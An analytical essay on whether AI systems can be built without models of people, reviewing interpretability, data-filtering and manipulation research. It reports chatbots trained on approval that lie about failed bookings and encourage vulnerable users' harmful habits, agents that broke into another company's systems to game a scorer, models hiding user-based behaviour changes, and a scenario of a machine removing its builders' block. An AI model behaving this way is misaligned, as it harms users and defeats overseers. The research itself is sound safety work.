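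*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) separates several abilities that the tests tend not to distinguish. Associative theory of mind links cues about someone's mental state to their likely behaviour. Causal theory of mind treats mental states as causes of behaviour, and planning theory of mind uses that causal understanding to choose how to change what someone thinks. The distinction matters for a behaviourist genie because its whitelist might allow something close to associative theory of mind. If models can persuade people without the planning ability, as the title claims, then removing only that ability would leave much of their influence intact.

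### How a probe works

Because a system can pass a test by using a shortcut, researchers have begun to study what happens inside it. A language model represents each piece of its input as a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at every layer. The final layer's numbers determine which word comes next. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers, so researchers often use a linear probe to find out what information the numbers carry.

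To build a probe for a user's age, for example, researchers collect conversations with users whose ages they know, run the network on them and record the activations at some layer. They choose a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for older users and low for younger ones. If the sum also sorts new conversations correctly, the activations carry information about age. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes its probes as outside sensors, because the network does not change while researchers fit them and does not normally receive their predictions.

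A successful probe does not show that the network uses what the probe found. Suppose the engineer who ordered the pump seal signs her messages "Dr". The network may retain the signature in case it has to address her by name. A probe could then read her level of education from the activations, even if her education has no effect on what the network writes about seals.

Researchers can test whether a network uses the information a probe found by changing the activations along the probe's direction, leaving the text alone, and checking whether the output changes as expected. They also make random changes of the same size for comparison, because any large disturbance can alter a network's answers. A successful intervention shows only that the edited activations can affect the output. To learn whether the network relies on the information in normal operation, researchers can delete it and see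 whether performance suffers.

### What characters believe

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used both probes and interventions in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*. In one of their stories, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers worked with Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, and fitted probes to its attention heads, the components that move information between words. Probes on many heads could identify what the pitcher really contained. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at identifying what Noor believed, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time.

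Before any intervention, Mistral answered 95% of the belief questions correctly when the character had seen the change and 33% when she had missed it. Pushing the activations along the direction for the character's belief had almost no effect, although that belief could be decoded with probes. Pushing them along a direction that separated her belief from reality raised the score on false beliefs to 66% and lowered the score on true beliefs to 85%. A random push changed little.

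The same intervention on a second model, DeepSeek-7B, raised the false-belief score from 47% to 74% and lowered the true-belief score from 73% to 63%. But the share of stories for which the model got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. Steering along this direction therefore changed the model's answers about beliefs, but it seems to have made DeepSeek more likely to say that a character was mistaken without making it much better at telling when she was.

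Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the steps by which a model reaches such an answer. In their stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills one with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee. When asked what Carla believes her container holds, the model answers "coffee". The researchers also ran the model on a second story in which the order was reversed and the drinks were new, so the right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They then copied the activations at the last word of the second run into the first run.

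When Prakash and colleagues copied from the late layers of Llama-3-70B, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases they tried. When they copied from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. The natural explanation is that these layers carry a position, "the first drink", which the model then looks up in whichever story it is processing. They call this a lookback, and found evidence of it in two other models, one with 405 billion parameters.

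The model also tracked who could see whom. If neither character could see the other's actions, the correct answer about the other's container was "unknown". When researchers copied in activations from a story in which one character could observe the other, the model named the drink instead. This suggests that the model uses a systematic procedure rather than a memorised response, at least for very simple stories that it already answered correctly. The procedure resembles keeping a record of who did what and who saw it. The stories don't test whether the model understands wishes or can predict what a mistaken person will do next.

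Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, investigated where a model separates a person's belief from the facts. If a capable model is told that Anna believes a red cup is blue, it answers "blue" when asked about Anna's belief and "red" when asked about the cup. The researchers found one set of activations that holds the colour and another, active when the model processes the question, that selects between Anna's view and reality. Editing the stored colour changed answers about reality as strongly as answers about belief, so the store does not mark its contents as someone's belief. Editing the selector made the model switch between the two colours already in the story. Deleting the selector's information also affected the model's normal answers, which suggests that the model relies on it.

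An auditor who inspected only the stored colour could not tell that it belonged to a model of Anna. The selecting mechanism may not be specific to minds either. The companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), argues that models use the same mechanism for fiction and for counterfactuals (statements about what would have happened otherwise). If so, a network that learned to read novels and hypothetical questions would already have much of what it needs to represent a false belief.

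Such machinery can form without any reward from people. *Mechanist* (2026) examined Pythia-1B, a small model trained only to predict text, at stages from 2,000 to 143,000 training steps. It identified attention heads whose removal damaged the model's ability to distinguish facts from beliefs, and these heads formed as that ability developed. Model size also matters. Steele and colleagues found that three models with about 3 billion parameters could not reliably infer what a character believed from what she had seen, while three with about 7 billion could.

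### What a network infers about its user

A model of the user is closer to what a behaviourist genie is supposed to lack than a model of a fictional character's mistaken belief, which poses little danger to anyone. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for a model of the user in a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They had language models role-play 13,900 conversations with users of an assigned age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, and fitted two kinds of probe. The reading probes used activations at the end of an added sentence that began "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute. The control probes used activations at the end of the user's last message.

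The researchers then pushed the activations towards one type of user or another while the model answered 30 questions for each attribute. GPT-4 judged which of two answers fitted which user.

| Attribute | Accuracy of reading probes | Success when steering with them | Accuracy of control probes | Success when steering with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 90% | 96% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 80% | 91% | 93% |
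| Education | 96% | 87% | 93% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 93% | 95% | 97% |

For every attribute, the reading probes were more accurate but less effective at changing the answers, so the best direction for detecting something need not be the best one for controlling it. Some effects would have been hard for a user to notice. The chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

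In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) disputes what the accuracy figures show. A probe's score means little unless we know how well the same thing can be predicted from the text alone. If counting words identifies a user's age group 95% of the time and a probe does so 97% of the time, the probe has gained only two of the five percentage points available. Garg trained a simple classifier on short word sequences from Chen's conversations. It was right 92% to 98% of the time, and all the reading probes' scores fell within its margin of error. The role-played users had been written to reveal the attribute, so Garg concludes that the accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

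This criticism does not apply to Chen's interventions. A word count can explain why a probe identifies a poor user, but not why changing the activations makes the direct flights disappear. Still, the interventions might have found a reaction to stereotyped conversations that has little to do with how a network treats real users. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) supports this concern. On a scale where 1 is perfect, probes fitted to explicit statements about the user scored at least 0.98 on similar statements but only about 0.4 on conversations from ordinary use. Probes fitted to ordinary conversations scored about 0.7 on such conversations.

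Holmov and colleagues gave three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions about the user in a conversation. They treated each model's answers as its beliefs, whether or not they were true. They then compressed the activations from the conversation into 128 numbers and inserted these into a second copy of the model that had not seen the conversation. They adjusted the compression until the second copy gave nearly the same answers about the user as the first. The 128 numbers therefore had to contain whatever the model needed to answer.

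Editing those numbers changed the answers far more effectively than editing the original activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, it switched 78% of answers to the intended one, compared with 21% for editing the original activations and 13% for random changes. However, it also changed 37% of answers about attributes the researchers were not trying to alter, which suggests that the network does not store a user's attributes entirely separately.

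Llama-3.1-8B refused 98% of a set of harmful requests. When the researchers shifted its representation of the user's intent from hostile towards benign, without changing the requests, refusals fell to 62%. Changing its representation of the user's gender affected refusals no more than a random disturbance did. None of the requests was a question about the user, so the model's representation of the user appears to affect what it does as well as what it says about people.

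Hostility, distrust, intolerance of errors and harmful intent all lay along nearly the same direction in the activations, and the training data included many deliberately harmful prompts. The direction may therefore partly represent how dangerous a conversation looks, rather than anything specific to the person. Lowering that estimate of danger would also make the network refuse less often.

*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) used a control like Garg's. It compared its probes with a classifier that only counted words and tested them on phrasings not used in fitting. It concluded that models represent a user's intent more reliably than they act on it. A model of the user that has no effect in one task is still a concern for a genie's builders, because further training could connect it to behaviour.

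The interventions are strong evidence that language models contain working representations of other people's beliefs and of their own users, but it is much less clear how detailed these are. Researchers need access to a network's activations for such experiments, so most have used open models far smaller than today's strongest systems. Holmov and colleagues cite one study of stronger models, a 2026 report by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues for the research organisation Transluce. Zhong's team found that frontier models changed their behaviour according to who they inferred the user was, but rarely mentioned doing so. Overseers who relied on a model's own account of its reasoning would miss most of this.

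### What reward adds

These models of people could have come entirely from predicting text. To find out what training on reward adds, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on approval from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and almost always behaved acceptably at first. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbots to produce more of what earned approval.

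Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When its tool failed, a booking assistant told users their tickets were booked, because users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead. In a therapy-like setting, users described a harmful habit, and the chatbot learned to encourage it when they wanted encouragement.

In the next version of the therapy experiment, only some users rewarded harmful advice. Their background information implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other users' background information implied that they were independent. Even when the gullible or overdependent users were only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits and give the rest appropriate advice.

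Even so few susceptible users can affect training. Suppose 70% of all users approve of sound advice, while 90% of susceptible users and 10% of the others approve of harmful advice. Among 1,000 users, 20 of them susceptible, a chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets 700 approvals on average, and one that gives everyone harmful advice gets 116. A chatbot that gives harmful advice only to the 20 and sound advice to the rest gets 704. Telling users apart adds only four approvals, but training that favours whatever scores well can still produce this behaviour.

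The experiment is good evidence that reward can make a system use information about people against them, but weaker evidence that reward improves that information. The cues were already in the text, and a network that had learned to predict human writing could probably tell a dependent person from an independent one before the new training began. The simulation also supplied each user's background, so the chatbot didn't have to look for it. Because the users were simulated, the results don't show how often real people would reward such advice.

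The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the chatbots' scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A developer who relied on those tests might not notice that a chatbot treated a small group of users differently.

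A second piece of evidence comes from what systems infer about their testers. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that after further training, written reasoning more often showed evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested.

Recognising a test can involve inferring that someone set up a situation for a purpose, which is simple reasoning about a mind. But a model might also learn that certain file names or unlikely scenarios usually occur in tests, without representing the people who wrote them. Because the measure counts what a model writes, a rise could mean that training made the model better at recognising tests, or only more inclined to mention them. The result is consistent with the claim that reward strengthens models of the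 people who judge a system, but it can't establish that claim.

### Agents and their scorer

The claim that systems seek such knowledge as a means needs different evidence, of a system taking steps to find out something it was not given. The closest case is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to METR's account, which beSpacific (2026) reposted as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. One of them was Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2022 essay about Alex.

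METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answers. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. Knowing how the scorer worked was useful to them in the same way that knowing the supervisor's attitude was useful to the machine choosing between two plans, and these agents went to considerable lengths to find out.

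This incident is some evidence that capable agents will seek information about whatever judges them. But it is only one incident, and the investigators had to infer the agents' motives from records of what they wrote and did. Nobody tested whether the agents' efforts to learn about the scorer changed when that knowledge was made more or less useful.

An agent can also model a scoring program without modelling a mind. Suppose a program awards a point whenever a file contains a certain phrase. An agent that knows this rule can predict every score without any idea of belief or trust. A human supervisor might ask why the phrase was there, become suspicious and check the agent's earlier work. Knowing the program's rule would be little help in predicting her, because the agent would need to know how people interpret evidence.

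The incident therefore supports the general argument about incentives more than it supports the claim about minds. If people set the reward, the same incentive would apply to knowledge about them, but none of the studies described here shows an agent gathering information about a human judge to score better. Researchers could test this directly by letting an agent give up points for information about a supervisor before it acts. In the earlier example, knowing her attitude was worth 1 point when the safe plan scored 5, and nothing when it scored 2. An agent that gave up half a point for the information in the first case but not in the second would be treating knowledge of a person as a means to a higher score.

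## Why an excluded subject tends to be modelled anyway

Language models already contain working models of people, and a capable agent usually benefits from having them. The builders of a behaviourist genie would still have to keep them out. Yudkowsky calls this kind of restriction an epistemic exclusion, a term that also covers AIs that do not model some part of physical or mathematical reality. In 2015 he wrote that nobody had investigated how to build an exclusion that would survive the AI's changes to itself. He also saw a more basic difficulty, that most facts are linked to many others.

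### The basement and the number 333

Yudkowsky asks how anyone could build an AI that predicts everything in the world very well except what is in your basement. Suppose the basement contains a freezer that runs only in some months. When it is running, it draws current and warms the floor above, and you buy more food at once. An AI with no model of the basement would make small mistakes about the electricity meter, the floor and your shopping, all in the same months. It could correct them all by adding one variable that tracks whether the freezer is on, though that variable might be unlabelled or labelled "seasonal adjustment".

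Yudkowsky expects many simple methods of exclusion to produce something that "wasn't technically a model of your basement, but played the same role". Such a stand-in is called a proxy model. Astronomers made the same kind of inference when they deduced the existence of Neptune from unexplained deviations in the orbit of Uranus, an example *Nonperson Predicates* mentions. An astronomer who had to predict the orbit of Uranus without mentioning Neptune would have needed to add an extra pull of the right strength and direction on every date. Anyone with a table of those pulls could have worked out where Neptune was.

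Yudkowsky's other example is a very good mathematician who must never learn whether 333 is prime. It isn't, because 3 × 111 = 333, and there are so many ways to find this out that the builders would have to damage a lot of arithmetic to hide it. For example, the digits add up to 9, and any number whose digits add up to a multiple of 3 is itself a multiple of 3. Yudkowsky wonders whether the mathematician would have to ignore digit rules like this one whenever 333 came up, and what would happen if someone asked it to multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1). Even if the builders blocked both routes, the mathematician could count the primes up to 332 and up to 334, get 67 both times, and conclude that 333 is not prime.

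An AI learns about the basement from observations, so its builders could at least try to reduce what it observes. The mathematician doesn't need observations, because the answer follows from rules it must have to do any mathematics.

### Power demand in two streets

A small example shows how a proxy arises. An electricity company wants to forecast evening demand in streets A and B. People in both streets tend to make the same plans, and on half of all evenings they intend to stay at home. Demand in each street is high with probability 0.9 on those evenings and 0.1 on the others. To someone who knows whether people intend to stay at home, demand in one street gives no further information about demand in the other.

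Suppose the company deletes the intention from its model and keeps only the demand figures. Each street is high on half of all evenings, so if the streets were independent, both would be high on 25% of evenings. The actual probability is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, which is 41%. A forecaster that assumes independence will therefore predict about 91 such evenings a year, when there are about 150. An accurate forecaster has to contain something that makes the two streets rise and fall together, and whatever does that serves the same function as the intention. Filtering the training data or erasing the concept of intention from a trained network would not remove the need for it, because the pattern is in the demand figures.

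With only two streets, the stand-in can be crude. The forecaster can predict street B's demand directly from street A's, since B's is high 82% of the time when A's is high. It needs no hidden variable, though A's demand alone is enough to guess the residents' intention correctly on 90% of evenings. With more streets, the stand-in becomes much more accurate. A forecaster that goes by the majority of readings from nine streets will be right about the intention on 99.9% of evenings.

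In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved a general result that explains why relabelling the variables doesn't help. If two sets of observations each reveal the same fact on their own, any variable that fully accounts for the connection between the sets must also determine that fact, because the variable must carry all the information the sets share. One of their examples is a gas at a steady temperature. Measuring any fair-sized portion of the gas gives the temperature, so a model that explains why distant portions agree must contain the temperature in some form.

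The result also holds approximately. If each set of observations leaves some uncertainty about the fact, the connecting variable can leave at most the sum of the two amounts. Uncertainty about the residents' intention starts at one bit. One street's demand leaves 0.47 bits, so with one street on each side the limit is 0.94 bits, and the theorem rules out almost nothing. Nine streets leave less than 0.005 bits, so with nine on each side the limit is below 0.01 bits, and any variable that fully explains why demand in the two groups moves together reveals the intention almost completely.

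An older theorem about predictions over time, from *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999), groups together all past records that lead to the same prediction of the future. It proves that a predictor that is as accurate as possible must keep these groups apart, though it may divide them further. If demand readings for one evening arrived from an endless row of streets, a forecaster with an endless record would need only two groups, one for records in which nine-tenths of the readings are high and one for records in which one-tenth are. Those groups match the two intentions exactly. According to *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025), a predictor built from such groups stores less information than any other equally accurate predictor. Training that favours accuracy and storing little information would therefore tend to push a network towards representing the variable its builders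 had deleted.

The variable doesn't have to represent a wish. If people stay in to watch football, the forecaster might do just as well with the match schedule. But the schedule would still reveal when the residents plan to be at home.

### How much accuracy the builders must give up

Preventing a proxy means accepting worse predictions. If the forecaster's best guess about the intention is right with probability q, its forecast for the next street is right with probability 0.1 + 0.8q. The more streets it consults, the better it does at both:

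| Other streets consulted | Chance of guessing the intention | Chance of forecasting the next street correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One | 90% | 82% |
| Three | 97.2% | 87.8% |
| Nine | 99.9% | 89.9% |
| Intention known | 100% | 90% |

The formula also works in reverse, as long as the intention is the only link between the streets. A forecaster that is right about the next street 82% of the time must have information that identifies the intention 90% of the time. Builders who want its information to identify the intention no more than 60% of the time have to accept forecasts that are right only 58% of the time.

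The loss grows when the machine has to predict many things at once. A forecaster that treats ten streets as independent puts the chance that all ten are high at about 1 in 1,000, when it is really about 1 in 6. Wentworth and Lorell measure such errors by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average penalty, in bits, for using the wrong probabilities. The penalty for assuming independence is 0.32 bits an evening for two streets and 4.3 bits for ten.

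### The parts the design would need

Arbital's list of what builders might need for a genie that can modify itself includes a nonperson predicate, a test Yudkowsky proposed for clearing programs that are definitely not people. The test would have to screen every hypothesis the AI might consider, every subprogram and every change the AI might make to itself, and still clear enough of them for the AI to work. In his original essay on the subject, Yudkowsky admitted that he had only trivial tests.

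A contributor to *[SEQ RERUN] Nonperson Predicates*, a later discussion of that essay, thought that a perfectly safe test would have to reject whatever it couldn't analyse, which is nearly everything. They suggested settling for something like a spam filter, which learns from labelled examples and estimates a probability. But nobody has a collection of programs reliably labelled as people or not people. An AI would also search for programs that predict well, and Yudkowsky (2015), in *Nonperson predicate*, expects that the pressure to model humans accurately would push it toward any loopholes in the test. If a filter wrongly cleared one person-like program in 10,000, an AI that searched a million of them would find about 100 that passed. It would select one of these if it predicted people better than the harmless programs did.

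A commenter on the original essay proposed a rule that would let the AI reason abstractly about a hypothesis involving a person, but not run it in detail. This would preserve more accuracy than discarding the hypothesis. However, the essay gives a reason to doubt this rule, because an element marked "abstract" is still part of a computation that might be sentient.

Arbital's list also includes a class of human models that is clearly safe. But individually safe models may be unsafe in combination. One yes-or-no fact about a customer, such as whether she usually stays in on Fridays, reveals very little, but twenty such facts sort customers into more than a million types. A machine that could predict how each type responds to a price rise would have something close to a personal model of every customer. The builders would have to limit both which statistics the machine keeps and how it combines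 them.

The machine must then recognise every question about people, including those about things that people have only partly affected. The example of the two streets shows how a detector could miss one. Suppose the builders permit only one statistic about the residents, that they are at home on half of all evenings. The machine may still model electrical equipment as well as it can, and the transformers in both streets heat up on the same evenings. A variable with two values, "hot mode" and "cool mode", would predict their temperatures well, but a detector looking for models of people would find only a model of transformers. Wherever the permitted model of people is inadequate, it causes errors in predictions about physical things, and the machine can correct those errors because it may model physical things without restriction.

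A stricter detector could treat anything people influence as a question about people. It would then flag the brine in the engineer's pumps, whose temperature rises when the morning shift starts. A table of shift times might cover that case, but the same rule would apply to harbour water, city air and nearly every manufactured object. The builders would lose much of the physical knowledge meant to make the genie useful.

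Distant civilisations should be easier to exclude because, with no aliens in view, nothing the machine observes seems to depend on them. In the street example, this would be like an intention that had no effect on demand. Demand would then be high on both streets on 25% of evenings, as if the streets were independent, and the forecaster would make no errors that a proxy could correct.

Distant minds are like the number 333 in another way, though, because a machine could reason its way to them from general knowledge without observing anything new, for instance by asking who might be simulating it. Arbital therefore calls for a way to recognise such an attempt and either shut it down or avoid the incentive to make it. Excluding these minds may reduce the machine's accuracy only slightly, but the builders still have to interrupt reasoning that follows from what the machine knows.

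### Whether the machine would keep the restriction

The remaining item on the list is reflective stability. Arbital's *Reflective stability* calls an agent stable in some respect if, when it can change its own code or build a successor, it will build only agents that think similarly in that respect. An agent that values only paperclips has a stable goal, because it would build only agents that also value paperclips. An agent that accepts any result above a threshold is less stable, because it might approve of a successor that maximises as well as one like itself, since it would expect the maximiser's results to be good enough.

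Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, illustrates a stable goal with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses the pill because he doesn't want people to die and knows what he would do after taking it. A machine would protect an exclusion in this way only if its goals gave it a reason to. A genie that cares only about making good seals would judge any change to itself by its effect on seals. In the earlier choice between two plans, knowing the supervisor's attitude raised the machine's expected payoff from 6 to 7, so the machine would benefit from replacing itself with a version that knew her attitude, if it could.

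The builders could make the exclusion part of the goal by subtracting 2 points whenever the machine models someone's attitude. A successor that modelled the supervisor would then score 5, and the machine would do better to stay as it was. But the penalty depends on how the builders define modelling an attitude. If the definition covers only variables labelled as attitudes, a successor with an equally good unlabelled proxy still scores the full 7. The machine could then be stable in avoiding labelled models of people while it improved its unlabelled ones.

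Stability also makes a faulty definition harder to repair. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* argues that most smart AIs would want to resist repeated changes to their goals, because such changes make the current goals less likely to be achieved. Builders who found a proxy and wanted to widen the exclusion would be making this kind of change. They need a machine that preserves the restriction when it modifies itself but lets them change it.

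Even a machine with good goals might remove an exclusion if it couldn't tell a well-meant block from tampering. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* makes this argument with a story about a machine whose builders have blocked it from thinking about distant superintelligences. The machine reads Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, in which hackers pursue an opponent whose delayed messages suggest he may be beyond Earth. It sees a resemblance to its own situation. Its makers are a different kind of mind, so it has to check who they really are.

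While trying to do so, the machine notices that something stops its thinking whenever it considers distant superintelligences in relation to its values. Its makers seem to have installed the block to protect it. But a distant superintelligence that had already gained control might have installed the same block to hide that, and might now be posing as the makers. The machine concludes that it has a duty to remove the block. After that, only its basic goals protect it from whatever such beings might persuade it to do.

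The essay's author would rather give the machine a sound defence against hostile reasoning, one it would have no reason to undo, but admits having "no idea how to do this". The author also concedes that this is only one scenario and that there are valid objections to generalising from it. More broadly, the author claims that exclusions are probably "metastable", meaning they last only until something disturbs them.

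The scenario requires the block to work imperfectly, because the machine can't suspect that a distant superintelligence planted it without considering what such a being would want, which the block should prevent. The block also isn't good evidence of tampering. If honest makers and tamperers would both be certain to install one, finding it leaves the probability of tampering unchanged. Makers could also tell the machine in advance about the block and its purpose, although a tamperer could forge the explanation.

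A machine might still act on a small suspicion if enough was at stake. Suppose it puts the chance of tampering at 1%, the loss from leaving a hostile block in place at 1,000, and the loss from removing an honest one at 5. It expects to lose 10 by leaving the block alone and about 5 by removing it. But removing an honest block exposes the machine to the threats the block was keeping out. If that raises the loss from 5 to 20, leaving the block in place is better. The argument therefore shows only that a sincere wish to serve its makers doesn't guarantee that a capable machine will keep an exclusion, not that such a machine would always remove one.

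A genie blocked from modelling people could likewise suspect that a thief or a rival company had tampered with it. A corrigible genie could report the block and wait for instructions, but this would help only if it could reliably establish who was giving them.

### An exclusion that is good enough

Yudkowsky ends his entry on epistemic exclusion by answering his own examples. He argues that builders want an exclusion for some practical purpose, and limited ignorance may be enough for it. The basement problem is so hard because it requires both the best possible predictions about everything else and no knowledge at all of the basement, and a genie's builders might not need either.

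How ignorant of minds a system must be depends on what its designers want to prevent. A yes-or-no variable for whether residents plan to stay in is far too simple to be a person, but a burglar could use it to choose which evenings to break in.

The builders can also reduce the machine's need for accurate predictions about people. If the electricity company keeps enough power in reserve for all ten streets, it doesn't have to forecast how many will have high demand, so a proxy for the residents' intention is no use for that decision. However, part of the reserve then sits idle on about 83% of evenings. Similarly, if the seal tolerates brine well above the pump's normal temperature, the genie has less need to predict how carefully the operators run the pump.

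This approach works only if the machine stops improving its predictions once they are good enough for the task. A system that keeps improving its accuracy wherever it can would build the proxy anyway. A forecaster that must predict the next street with 80% accuracy could stop after consulting one other street, but it could already guess the residents' intention 90% of the time. If the target were 55%, it would only need to be able to guess the intention about 56% of the time.

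To limit manipulation, builders could choose such a target by testing how often machines held to different levels of accuracy change people's decisions, though a more capable machine might do more with the same information. They have no comparable test for mindcrime, because nobody knows how detailed a model of a person has to be before it can suffer.

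## Withholding or erasing knowledge about people

The most direct way to keep a machine from using a model of people is to never let it learn one. If it learns one anyway, its builders can try to remove the model. Both approaches change what the machine knows but not its goals, so it might still build a substitute for whatever knowledge is missing.

### Training on science or in artificial worlds

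In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described STEM AI, a design in which developers would train a network only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, such as proving theorems. They would also use transparency tools to inspect its internal activity and check that it wasn't modelling anything outside these subjects.

The inspection matters because technical problems also contain information about people. Suppose some engineering exercises require the cables of a passenger lift to be twice as strong for their load as those of a goods hoist. A model would predict these requirements better if it learned that the people who set them care more about some loads than others. Textbook dimensions for stairs and handles would also reveal the size of a human body.

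Hubinger also noticed, as Yudkowsky had with his own second design, that a model that thinks only about science might build another that thinks about other things too. He suggested that developers could either prevent the system from creating any optimisers or make sure that each one pursued only its immediate result, but he wasn't sure which was right. He hoped that the absence of human models would make either condition easier to enforce, because modelling an agent can make a system more like an agent itself.

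In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant suggested training AI in virtual worlds that a program generates from rules and random numbers. They thought an AI trained this way would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. But they warned that even abstract puzzles contain some information about their designers. Suppose the designers discard every world that has no exit. A system that finds two doors, one of them sealed, can conclude that the other leads out. Nothing in the world's physics implies this, so the system has learned something about the designers' choices.

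That leak is small and would be little help in manipulating a supervisor. Other players would be a bigger problem, because a system that competes or trades with them will learn to model agents, as the poker program did, even if it never meets a human. To prevent this, the builders would have to leave other agents out of the worlds, and the system would then miss whatever it might have learned from competition.

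Kumar and Garrabrant thought developers should decide early whether a system will model people, because human modelling is worth doing very well or not at all. A system that had learned only a partial model of people might know enough to exploit their mistakes but too little to understand what they wanted. Neither of these designs has been tested at large scale.

### Filtering the training text

Developers who need human writing can still leave some of it out. No one seems to have published an experiment that filtered human psychology out of a training set and then measured what the model could predict about people. The nearest evidence concerns biology and medicine.

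In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce language models that knew little of the biology relevant to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list that another language model had compiled from about 24,000 scientific documents. A strict version discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version gave some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept the ones that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

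O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with harmless questions on related subjects. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to assess each possible answer separately, and they showed no apparent loss of ability in other subjects. Multiple-choice scores were harder to interpret, because always choosing the longest option gave 46% on the original test, where random guessing would give 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. A test of a genie's ignorance of people would need similar precautions, since a system can answer many questions about feelings from their wording.

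They then tried to teach the models what the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with other safeguards could withstand. This attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues argued that suitable text would be a bigger obstacle than computing time, because an attacker might have to pay experts to assemble it. But text about people is easy to find, since any novel would do, and so would a genie's own correspondence with the engineer.

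Filtering also failed when the researchers supplied the knowledge in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for non-experts but easy for someone who had read the summary of a certain paper. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Finding an answer in a paragraph is easier than applying a theory of human motives, so the result may not fully apply to behaviourist genies. Still, a filtered genie that could read a psychology textbook would probably regain some of the knowledge its builders had withheld.

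This weakness might help the builders of a behaviourist genie. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could withhold a subject from a model and give trusted users access to a database about it. Builders could likewise train a genie without text about people and supply the allowed statistics, such as how tightly fitters turn bolts, whenever a task needed them. They could change the whitelist without retraining the system.

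Later work found that filtering can be more precise and that it works better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens. This reduced medical ability as much as discarding whole documents did, and it did less damage to other abilities. For their largest models, filtering slowed the learning of medicine 7,000-fold, measured in computation. They could still train the filtered models to respond as intended to medical questions. If this held for psychology, a genie could know very little about people and still follow a rule about when to stop and ask.

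Psychology is probably much harder to filter than medicine, though. O'Brien and colleagues noted that filtering seems to work for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, while other researchers who filtered out toxic text did not get reliably safer models. O'Brien's team suspect that filtering can suppress knowledge better than general tendencies, which a model can show without precise knowledge. Findings from persuasion research are similarly precise and rare, so a filter might remove most of them. But the ordinary knowledge that people resent being deceived is implicit in news reports, emails and children's stories, and a filter that removed all of these would leave little general writing.

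How quickly models develop an understanding of minds gives a rough idea of how hard it would be to prevent by filtering. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 models did better than chance on false-belief tasks only after 12.5% of their training data. If only the amount of text about people mattered, a filter would have to remove more than seven-eighths of it to keep such a model at chance. Training on eight times as much text, filtered in the same way, would then undo the effect. The same models changed little on these tasks during a later stage of specialised training, so filtering only that stage would probably come too late.

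Replacing true information with false doesn't seem to be an easy way to solve this. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the biology papers with errors, then added the altered papers to the training data. This reduced the models' knowledge no more than filtering alone did, and further training on the false papers often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspected that familiarity with the vocabulary had helped the models guess.

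### What hiding people would do for honesty

In June 2021 Christiano considered whether withholding information about people could make an AI answer questions honestly. He started from a simple training method described in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. Developers train an AI to do some task and also to answer questions about the world. The training questions are only ones that people can answer reliably, and the developers hope the AI will answer harder ones just as truthfully.

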